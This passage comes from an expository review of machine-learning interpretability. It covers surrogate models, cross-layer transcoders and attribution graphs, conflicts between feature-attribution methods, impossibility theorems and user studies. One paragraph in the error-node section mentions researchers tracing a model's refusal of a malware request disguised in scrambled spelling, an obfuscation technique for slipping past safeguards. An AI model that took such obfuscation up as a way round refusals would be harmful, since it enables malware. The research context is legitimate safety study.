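| "No", and both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons nearly closes within one answer, and it reverses when both models are right. Keeping only correct predictions narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower r², so the last two rows exaggerate the reversal. The study therefore doesn't establish that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons. But models that usually give the same answer often differ in which sentences influence them. Their agreement on influence stays between 0.43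 and 0.56 in every row, far below the 0.913 that repeated measurements reach.

An average like this also doesn't show when a surrogate is useful. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5-14B, picked out GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence by word overlap 63%. In the remaining prompts, Qwen succeeded only 47% of the time. Its confidence in the answer did not predict when it would succeed.

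Similar internals were also poor evidence of shared reasons. Attention patterns matched closely among the open models, with a median r² of 0.90, but one model's attention to a sentence predicted less than 1% of the variation in that sentence's influence on another model's answer.

To get evidence that the two models share features, an auditor has to change one input in both and compare the responses, as in the test that exposed the missing postcode. This requires the target's output probabilities but no access to its internals. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their probabilities aren't available. An auditor who can run this test on a particular case doesn't need the surrogate to find out which sentence mattered there. The surrogate is useful when the auditor checks it on a sample of cases and then relies on it for similar ones, or uses it to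 form hypotheses about internals that the owner keeps closed.

### Capturing what makes the target accurate

People also use surrogates to find out what a successful model has learned. If a neural network predicts medical costs better than a simple formula, a surrogate that closely matches the network's outputs might seem to show why.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested this with a linearity score, which is the R² between a network's predictions and those of its linear surrogate, the weighted sum of inputs that best imitates it. A score near 1 means the network behaves almost like a weighted sum. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. When compared with the actual costs, the network's predictions had an R² of 0.87, those of a linear model trained directly on the data had 0.78, and the surrogate's had only 0.67.

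The surrogate failed to match 8% of the variation in the network's predictions. That gap is substantial, because the network's R² was only nine percentage points higher than the linear model's. A surrogate can reproduce everything the network shares with a simpler model and still miss everything that makes the network better. This surrogate was a weighted sum, so it could not fit the data better than the linear model, which was already the best weighted sum.

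It is more surprising that the surrogate did worse than the linear model. If the network predicted exactly the average cost for people with each set of features, the weighted sum that best fits the network would also best fit the costs, so the surrogate and the linear model would be identical. The surrogate can do worse only by copying the network's errors. If all three models had been fitted perfectly to one large population, these figures would mean that a weighted sum could explain 0.11 of the 0.13 of the variance that the network leaves unexplained, and that adding this sum to the network would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. This is hard to believe, so some of the gap probably comes from the details of the fitting or from a small test sample. Eshbaugh mentions several cases in which a surrogate did worse than a linear model, but the reported results show only this one.

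The paper's housing data provide clearer evidence that fidelity can stay the same while accuracy changes. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in those districts and in the richest tenth, which was excluded from training. In the middle districts, the surrogate's typical error was 0.718, compared with 0.519 for the network. In the richest districts, the surrogate's error rose to 0.841, but the network's rose to 0.927, making the network the less accurate of the two.

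A surrogate can keep some of its target's advantage in accuracy. The decision trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted from neural networks were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. To check whether a surrogate has kept what makes its target accurate, an analyst has to test it against true outcomes and compare it with a model of the same form trained on the data.

The cases that reveal most about what a model has learned are those it gets right and a simpler model gets wrong. Suppose a network classifies 870 of 1,000 borrowers correctly and a rule list classifies 800 correctly. The network alone is right on 100 of them, and the rule list alone on 30. A surrogate that matches the network on 92% of borrowers disagrees with it on 80, and all 80 could be among the 100 that only the network gets right.

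### Replacement models

The surrogates described so far copy only a model's final output. A replacement model copies a neural network layer by layer, so it comes closer to meeting Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard that an explanation's intermediate steps must also match the network's.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. The neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a substitute for the MLP, called a transcoder, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder learns to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input. It has many more units than the MLP, but only a few are active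 at a time. Researchers call these units features, a term also used for a model's inputs, such as the items on an application form. They work out what each unit represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

Anthropic's version lets a feature affect several layers at once. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it, each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the network's activity at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ,

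a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of D_k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the network's activity at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists how active each feature is, and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's true output, y_ℓ. E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold. Training minimises

sum over layers of ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + penalty for active features

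This has the same form as the trade-off between misfit and size for a global surrogate, except that the misfit covers every layer and the penalty applies to the number of features active at once. The total number of features can be much larger. For a small 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token.

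The researchers then replaced the outputs of all the MLPs with the transcoder's estimates. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, the match was much poorer than the errors in individual layers might suggest, since the transcoder left only about 11.5% of the MLPs' output unaccounted for. Errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones, so the transcoder receives activity unlike any it was trained on.

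How closely a replacement matches the original model varies widely with the model and the test. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator and got pictures with the same composition and style but different textures, edges and small objects. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that replacing the late layers of an image classifier hardly affected accuracy, while replacing every layer clearly reduced it.

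### The unexplained remainder

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt, because a replacement that gives a different answer from the original half the time isn't a good basis for explaining a particular answer. They run the original on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values from that run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

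This perfect match is not evidence for the explanation, because the correction would produce it with any transcoder, however bad. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 on a prompt and the transcoder estimates 7. The correction is 3, which brings the total to 10. If the MLP outputs 16 on a different prompt and the transcoder estimates 9, the old correction gives 12 instead of 16. The match holds only for the input that supplied the corrections, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes.

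The corrections are at least visible. Researchers draw the local replacement model as an attribution graph, in which nodes stand for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and arrows show how much each node contributes to the next. In one example, the model completes the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three main paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying each word's first letter, to the output. The corrections appear as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no arrows leading into them, so nobody can trace where their contribution came from.

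Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes. In a chain of ten steps where error nodes supply 5% of the input at each step, completeness is 0.95, but the replacement score is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

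Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for a representative prompt. The scores were 0.37 and 0.78 with a separate transcoder for each layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reaches replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B, a larger open model. Middle layers are the hardest to imitate, so the method activates the 360 strongest features across the whole network instead of the ten strongest in each layer. Averaged over 100 prompts, the replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617, with a completeness score of 0.902. The transcoders still left 27% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained.

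Zhuo and colleagues also found that a transcoder can get a higher replacement score while copying the model less closely. A transcoder of the older type scored 0.589, higher than the one with ten features per layer, although it left more variation unexplained (32% compared with 28%). It used 452 active features per token instead of 360, and Zhuo and colleagues attribute its score to the additional paths.

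Sometimes there are too many error nodes to explain an output. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. Safety researchers would particularly want to explain the model's response to such a prompt, but the prompt is unlike the text the transcoder was trained on.

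Neither score measures what the graph omits because the attention is frozen. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by finding what followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. The graph links the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph links the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Such a graph could have few error nodes and still omit the step a reader most wants to understand.

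Some researchers are trying to fill this gap by replacing attention as well. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) does this for a chess model, with substitutes that explain more than 60% of the variation in every component's output.

### Whether the copy works in the same way

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with no error on its training data might still compute its outputs differently from the original network. Letting features skip layers makes this more likely. Suppose a lender's network first computes whether an applicant has both a steady job and a clean record, and a later layer combines the result with income. A cross-layer feature could read all three facts early and write the answer directly to the later layer. Every layer's output would still match the original network's, but the graph would show one step instead of two.

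*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small artificial network whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder rewrote multi-step computations as sums of single steps. The penalty for active features can encourage this, because a direct route may need fewer of them. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a real model, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to reinforce each other over several layers. This exchange appears in a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer, but not in the cross-layer graph.

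In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found related problems in transcoders that each copy a single layer. They compared these with a simpler substitute that keeps only the MLP's most active neurons and adjusts their combined output with one learned formula. The transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, but the simpler substitute gave predictions closer to the original model's. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

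They also compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 means the response patterns are identical, agreement was about 0.3 in one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B. Features that closely resembled a single neuron accounted for nearly all of this agreement, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05 alone. When they retrained a transcoder with 32,000 features from a different random start, about 9,800 features reappeared, of which 7,600 resembled single neurons. The rest of the features depended largely on the random start, which is a reason to doubt that they describe the network.

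The other features may still be useful despite these results. In three-quarters of cases, a transcoder had a feature that responded to a particular two-word phrase, whereas single neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases this way. They also looked only briefly at cross-layer transcoders.

Other groups have repeated and extended Anthropic's work. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Replication shows that different teams can get similar graphs, but those graphs may still be unfaithful to the model, because transcoders trained in the same way may share the same shortcuts.

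Researchers get more direct evidence by intervening in the original network. If the graph shows that one feature activates another, they can suppress the first and see whether the second weakens. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence their graphs predicted and the effect they measured. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions (about 0.8 out of 1), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

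In their case studies, they usually changed several features together, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used the layer where the effect was largest. These tests support a modest claim, such as that a group of features makes the model more likely to say "DAG". The whole graph would be supported only if its predictions also held for changes to individual features at any layer. A claim that the same mechanism works elsewhere would need tests on other prompts. Even then, the identifiability problem would remain.

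## When explanations disagree, and what feature attribution cannot tell

Two explanations of the same decision can differ without either being wrong, because they may answer different questions.

### One applicant, several correct numbers

The applicant in the earlier example has a steady job and a clean payment record, which together earn a score of 0.9. Either one alone earns 0.2, and having neither earns 0.1. If this applicant lost the clean record, the score would fall by 0.7. If someone with neither feature gained a clean record, their score would rise by 0.1. The Shapley value of the clean record, 0.4, is the average of these two changes. An applicant who worries about missing a payment needs the 0.7, and someone who has neither feature needs the 0.1.

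The question asked can also change which feature ranks first. Suppose a black box starts at 0.1, adds 0.3 if the applicant has a steady job, a guarantor or both, and adds 0.2 for a clean record. An applicant with all three scores 0.6.

| Feature | Drop if the applicant loses it | Gain for someone with no features | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
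| Clean record | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

A method that removes features puts the clean record first, and a method that adds them puts it last.

Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that a disagreement points to a fault only if both methods were meant to calculate the same quantity. They suggest checking that the two methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing how each fills in absent features. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how a method fills in absent features and how it treats joint effects, and searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree. *XALIGN* (2026) recommends treating disagreement as a source of insight. An analyst who saw both rankings in the table could work out that a job and a guarantor substitute for each other, which neither ranking shows alone.

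### How often methods conflict

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) begins with interviews of 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought it pointless to compare raw scores, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are on different scales. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

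Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the features with the largest scores. Suppose two methods produce these top threes, with signs showing whether each feature raised or lowered the score:

- Method A: income (+), debt (−), postcode (−)
- Method B: income (−), postcode (−), debt (−)

Feature agreement is the share of top features that the lists have in common, which is 100% here. Rank agreement also requires the same position, and only income meets this, so it is 33%. Sign agreement requires the same sign instead of the same position and is 67%. Signed rank agreement requires both and is 0%. The remaining measures compare how the methods order whichever features the reader chooses, using either a standard rank correlation or the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order.

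The researchers applied six methods to models of tabular data, news text and photographs: LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient and two variants of the plain gradient. The plain gradient gives the model's slope at the input for each feature. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, and Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value.

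For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that they tended to put the features in opposite orders. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the first two both conflicted with the last two. One would expect this if much of the disagreement arises because the methods calculate different quantities.

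Disagreement was greater on credit data with 20 features, and greater still on news text, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP when both scored whole regions of the picture, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed. But chance inflates feature agreement on the COMPAS data. Two top-five lists drawn at random from its seven features share 71% of their features on average, so high agreement there means very little.

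More recent results are similar. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that the overall rankings from LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features. Those eight form 28 pairs, and the reported correlation implies that the methods put 20 of the pairs in the same order. Chance would give 14 on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. A lender could safely say that both methods identified roughly the same group of features, but not which feature mattered most.

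### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it had appeared. In another third, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

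Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky because it means judging a description of the model by one's beliefs about the world. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input assigned importance only to age and race, and saw this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who always picks the more plausible explanation could discard such a warning.

The study's best-known figure is that 86% of respondents either used arbitrary rules of thumb or had no way to resolve disagreements between explanations in their work. That figure comes from only 14 people. Seven used rules of thumb, five had no method, and the other two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 96%.

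### Repeated runs, similar people and retrained models

A single method can also give different explanations of the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that rejects a loan applicant with high confidence. In one run, SHAP's top three features were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run on the same network and applicant, they were savings, the status of the checking account and credit history.

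SHAP fills in absent features from a sample of other people's records, and a different sample gives slightly different scores. If three features score 0.051, 0.050 and 0.049, errors of 0.003 can put them in any order. Hwang and colleagues found that rankings changed between runs even when the overall distance between the two sets of scores looked negligible. An analyst who checks only that distance would conclude that the explanations are stable, even when an applicant's list of reasons has changed.

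How often this happens depends on the data. With 100 sampled records and a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs on the same type of network gave different top features in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, including the one that included the rejected applicant, the usual top feature came first in 96% to 97% of runs, so the example is not typical. Confident predictions generally had more stable explanations than borderline ones.

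An analyst can make the runs agree by using a few representative records instead of a random sample. But the absent features then take different values, which changes what the scores measure. Scores that are identical in every run may therefore not measure what the analyst intended. For a decision tree trained on the 45,000 borrowers, Hwang and colleagues compared explanations from both approaches with explanations that used all the training records. The top three features differed by more than a randomised reference level in 89% of comparisons with representative records and 6% with random samples.

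LIME seems to vary more between runs than SHAP does. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people from US census data. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found SHAP's rankings more stable than LIME's for decision trees and logistic regressions on four datasets.

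Patel's main experiment rounded each person's age to a typical value for an age band before passing it to the forest. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 counted as 29. The forest's yes-or-no prediction changed for at most 5.8% of people. But between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, kept their prediction while their SHAP score for age changed by more than it normally does between repeated runs. The order of the features barely changed. These changes in score aren't necessarily errors. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, the rounding is equivalent to explaining the same forest's prediction for a person with the rounded age, compared with other people whose ages are also rounded.

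Sometimes a correct explanation has to change abruptly between similar people. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least €40,000 of income or at least €40,000 of savings. For an applicant with an income of €38,000 and savings of €37,000, the smallest change that would secure approval is to earn €2,000 more. For an applicant with the figures reversed, it is to save €2,000 more. A method that gave both applicants the same advice would be stable, but one of them would have to find €3,000 instead of €2,000.

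Retraining the model can also change the explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared SHAP rankings from 50 models trained on breast cancer data. Two measurements of the cell nuclei, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. For three other pairs of strongly correlated features, the order flipped 28% to 42% of the time. Each ranking may be faithful to its own model, but a scientist who publishes one as a list of key predictors might get a different list from the next model. This doesn't happen on every dataset. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that 27 models of wine quality, from two model families, all had the same top feature on practically every test input.

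### Why a feature's score does not reveal its direction

Even if every method and every run gave the same scores, the reader might not be able to answer their question from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024).

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over some baseline inputs:

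φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average f(baseline)

Some models add up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d). For such a model, a linear attribution method gives each feature the score that its function would receive alone.

Completeness is appealing because the explanation accounts for the model's whole score, and linearity because a change in how the model treats debt doesn't alter the credit given to income. But together they tie each feature's attribution to the total change between the baseline and the input, and that total doesn't determine what the model does near the input.

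One feature is enough to show the problem. Let t move from a baseline of 0 to the applicant's value of 1, and compare two models:

| t | Model A: t | Model B: 4t − 3t² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.77 |

Both models rise from 0 to 1, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But the slope of model B is 4 − 6t, which is −2 at the applicant's value, compared with +1 for model A. An applicant who raises t slightly will do better under model A and worse under model B. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes on the way from 0 to 1, so B's early rise cancels its later fall.

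Suppose an analyst sees the score of 1 and has to say whether the model is rising or falling at the input. Any rule the analyst follows must treat the two models alike, because both have the same score. If the rule answers "rising" with probability p, it is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the analyst ignored the explanation and tossed a coin. Running the method again or presenting the score more clearly would not help.

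Linearity extends this result to models with many features. If a model's output is a sum in which one term depends only on income, that term can change from t to 4t − 3t² without altering any feature's score. The theorem requires only that the class of possible models be rich enough to allow such changes, and neural networks easily meet this condition. It applies to questions about the model's behaviour near an input, including whether a proposed action would improve an applicant's result.

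This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, but the scores may still be a useful guide to many of the models people train. The applicant can't tell from the score alone whether it came from one of those models.

### What the theorem leaves open

The problem disappears if the reader knows the model is a weighted sum. The slope is then the same everywhere, so the reader can recover it by dividing the score by the feature's distance from the baseline. The reader could also rule out Model B, which is not a weighted sum.

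The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. By definition, a nonzero gradient gives the correct direction for a small enough change, and it correctly separates models A and B. But it doesn't show how small the change has to be. For example, the function t + 0.001 sin(5,000t) never differs from t by more than 0.001, so its graph looks like a straight line, yet its slope varies between −4 and 6. The gradient at any one point is therefore almost useless for predicting whether the function rises or falls over a larger change.

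*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* generalises this problem to several methods. It calls an explanation informative if the explanation rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the reader could not already rule out from the prediction alone. This depends on what the reader knows about the model. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the reader knows a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Suppose a lender's score rises by 2 points per €1,000 of income, and this slope can change by at most 0.1 for each additional €1,000. The score must then keep rising for the next €20,000. Without the limit, it could start falling within the next €100.

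SHAP is informative about decision trees with a known maximum depth but not about trees of unlimited depth. In the usual version, an applicant's Shapley values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. For somebody aged 40 with an income of €30,000, these are inputs with an age of exactly 40 or an income of exactly €30,000. A deep enough tree could therefore treat a person aged 41 with an income of €30,100 in any way without changing the applicant's explanation. Collecting explanations for more applicants doesn't remove the problem, however many there are.

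A counterfactual is more informative if it comes with a guarantee. "With €5,000 less debt you would have qualified" gives the result for one alternative application. If the lender can also guarantee that no smaller change of any kind would have been enough, the applicant learns that every application closer to their own would have been rejected too. In practice, the search programs that find counterfactuals don't provide this guarantee.

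This standard is demanding because it counts only conclusions the reader can draw with certainty. Under it, an anchor with 95% precision is uninformative about trees of unlimited depth, because a tree could give any answers on a finite set of applicants and still keep that precision overall. But a branch manager who knows that 95% of applicants who satisfy a rule get the same answer can make good forecasts. The paper leaves such high-probability reasoning to future work and acknowledges that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

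The simplest way to find out how a model behaves near an input is to query it there. Two queries, at 1 and 1.1, are enough to distinguish model A from model B. More features and a less specific question require more queries, but attribution methods also use many. In Patel's experiment, each KernelSHAP explanation combined 1,500 sets of features with 40 background records, for 60,000 inputs in all. An analyst who can run that many queries can usually test the question directly, provided that somebody has stated it.

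### When the lender chooses the explanation

Engineers who find that two explanations conflict can usually investigate, because they all want the model to work. When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant wants grounds to challenge the refusal, while the lender, which has to supply the explanation, would prefer one that nobody can use against it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls the engineers' situation cooperative and the applicant's adversarial.

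The lender also chooses the explanation method, the settings, the reference data and the model itself, usually with no agreed standard for any of them. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. All of them were true of the model, so a lender could choose whichever suited it without saying anything false. People can also produce deliberately misleading explanations, but the argument doesn't depend on deceit.

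A regulator could require every lender to use the same explanation method with the same settings, but lenders could still influence the explanations through their choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ for a person who received the same prediction from both. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an outside examiner could show that either model was the wrong one to use. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this when parties have opposed interests.

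An examiner must be able to query the model even to check whether an explanation fits it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with this access should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on independently chosen data. Their argument is convincing for questions about discrimination, where the examiner knows what to measure, but they don't claim that queries can settle every legal question.

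Most refused applicants can't query the model, so they have to rely on what the lender tells them. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts to assess explanations under European data protection law, and the experts considered SHAP plots only partly suitable for contesting a decision. One comment was that customers would at least "know where to further inquire". An incomplete explanation can still help in this way, unless the lender has chosen one that directs the applicant away from the feature they would want to challenge.

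## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A refused applicant, a loan officer and the engineer who built the lender's model would each use an explanation differently, so it might help one of them and not the others. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) builds this into its definition, under which a method explains something only if it produces understanding in a particular group of readers with their own background knowledge. The view that interpretability is a set of tools depends on evidence that methods produce this understanding.

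### Developers who look for faults

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, reported a well-known success with an image classifier. The classifier was trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call any animal on a snowy background a wolf. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations, which picked out the snow.

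Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no control group, so some students might have thought of the snow on a second look anyway, but the change is large. A more serious limitation is that this fault was easy to recognise, because snow fills whole patches of a picture, which LIME can highlight, and both of the classifier's mistakes pointed to the background.

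The same researchers also asked people without machine learning expertise to improve the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". Participants looked at ten explanations at a time and marked words that the classifier should ignore. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, the classifiers did much better on websites about religion than the original, which had got only 57.3% of them right. Each round took a participant under four minutes. Here, too, people could see that the highlighted words had nothing to do with religion.

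In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations help readers who haven't been told what to look for. They trained image models to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of hands. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time. Feature attributions usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image. But they also tended to highlight it for sound models that ignored it, and they did poorly when the cue was a blurred background.

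The researchers then asked 200people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of two groups received a warning about possible false cues. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad's attributions, a ranking of influential training images, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names. The table gives the median ratings.

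| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who hadn't been warned didn't clearly reject the faulty model, whichever method they used. Adebayo and colleagues call the methods ineffective for this purpose, which is a little harsher than the medians justify, because SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating by a point without changing the sound model's. The training images made people equally doubtful about both models. Among participants who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV can find a cue only if somebody thinks to test for it.

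The study covered image models and did not test LIME or SHAP. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes its general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It also proposes a way to compare different types of method on this task. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a developer has to notice and understand it.

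Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found in *Interpreting Interpretability* that explanations often fail to help data scientists. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company census records, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. Five used SHAP to explain a black box, and six used plots of an interpretable additive model. The researchers had planted four faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at 38.

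Participants answered a question aimed at each fault, and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing it. Together they noticed the faults on 11 of 44 possible occasions. One participant saw the spike at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant was using the interpretable model, so people can overtrust accurate descriptions of a model as well as post-hoc ones.

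Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Around half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features looked the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately say what the score on a local explanation measured, and only 1.9% could for the global plots. People who used the interpretable model read its plots more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and with less mental effort. This gives some support to Rudin's position, although the two tools also draw their plots differently.

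### What practitioners report

People may feel that an explanation helped them even if they misread it, which makes the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues hard to interpret. In it, 34 researchers and practitioners described a recent project that used post-hoc explanations. Twenty-six (76.5%) said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. Fifteen (44.1%) said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, so at least seven of the 34 must have found explanations helpful without knowing how to check them. Eight (23.5%) had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

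With so few respondents, the true share who found explanations helpful could be anywhere from about 60% to 88%, even if the sample had been random. The sample was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part. Also, 70.6% of the respondents worked in academia, so the survey provides little evidence about banks or hospitals.

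This small, self-selected sample shows that some experienced users rely on explanations they can't check, but it is weaker evidence of how many do. It can't show that the explanations were correct or that the projects would have gone worse without them, because "helped" was each respondent's own judgement. The researchers left out nine other people who had used only interpretable models. All nine reported moderate or significant help, but they are too few for a useful comparison.

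### Decision-makers who already have a prediction

Suppose a lender's officers make the final decision with advice from a model. To find out whether explanations help them, researchers have to compare officers who see a prediction and an explanation with officers who see only the prediction. If researchers used unaided officers as the comparison instead, they would attribute the prediction's effect to the explanation.

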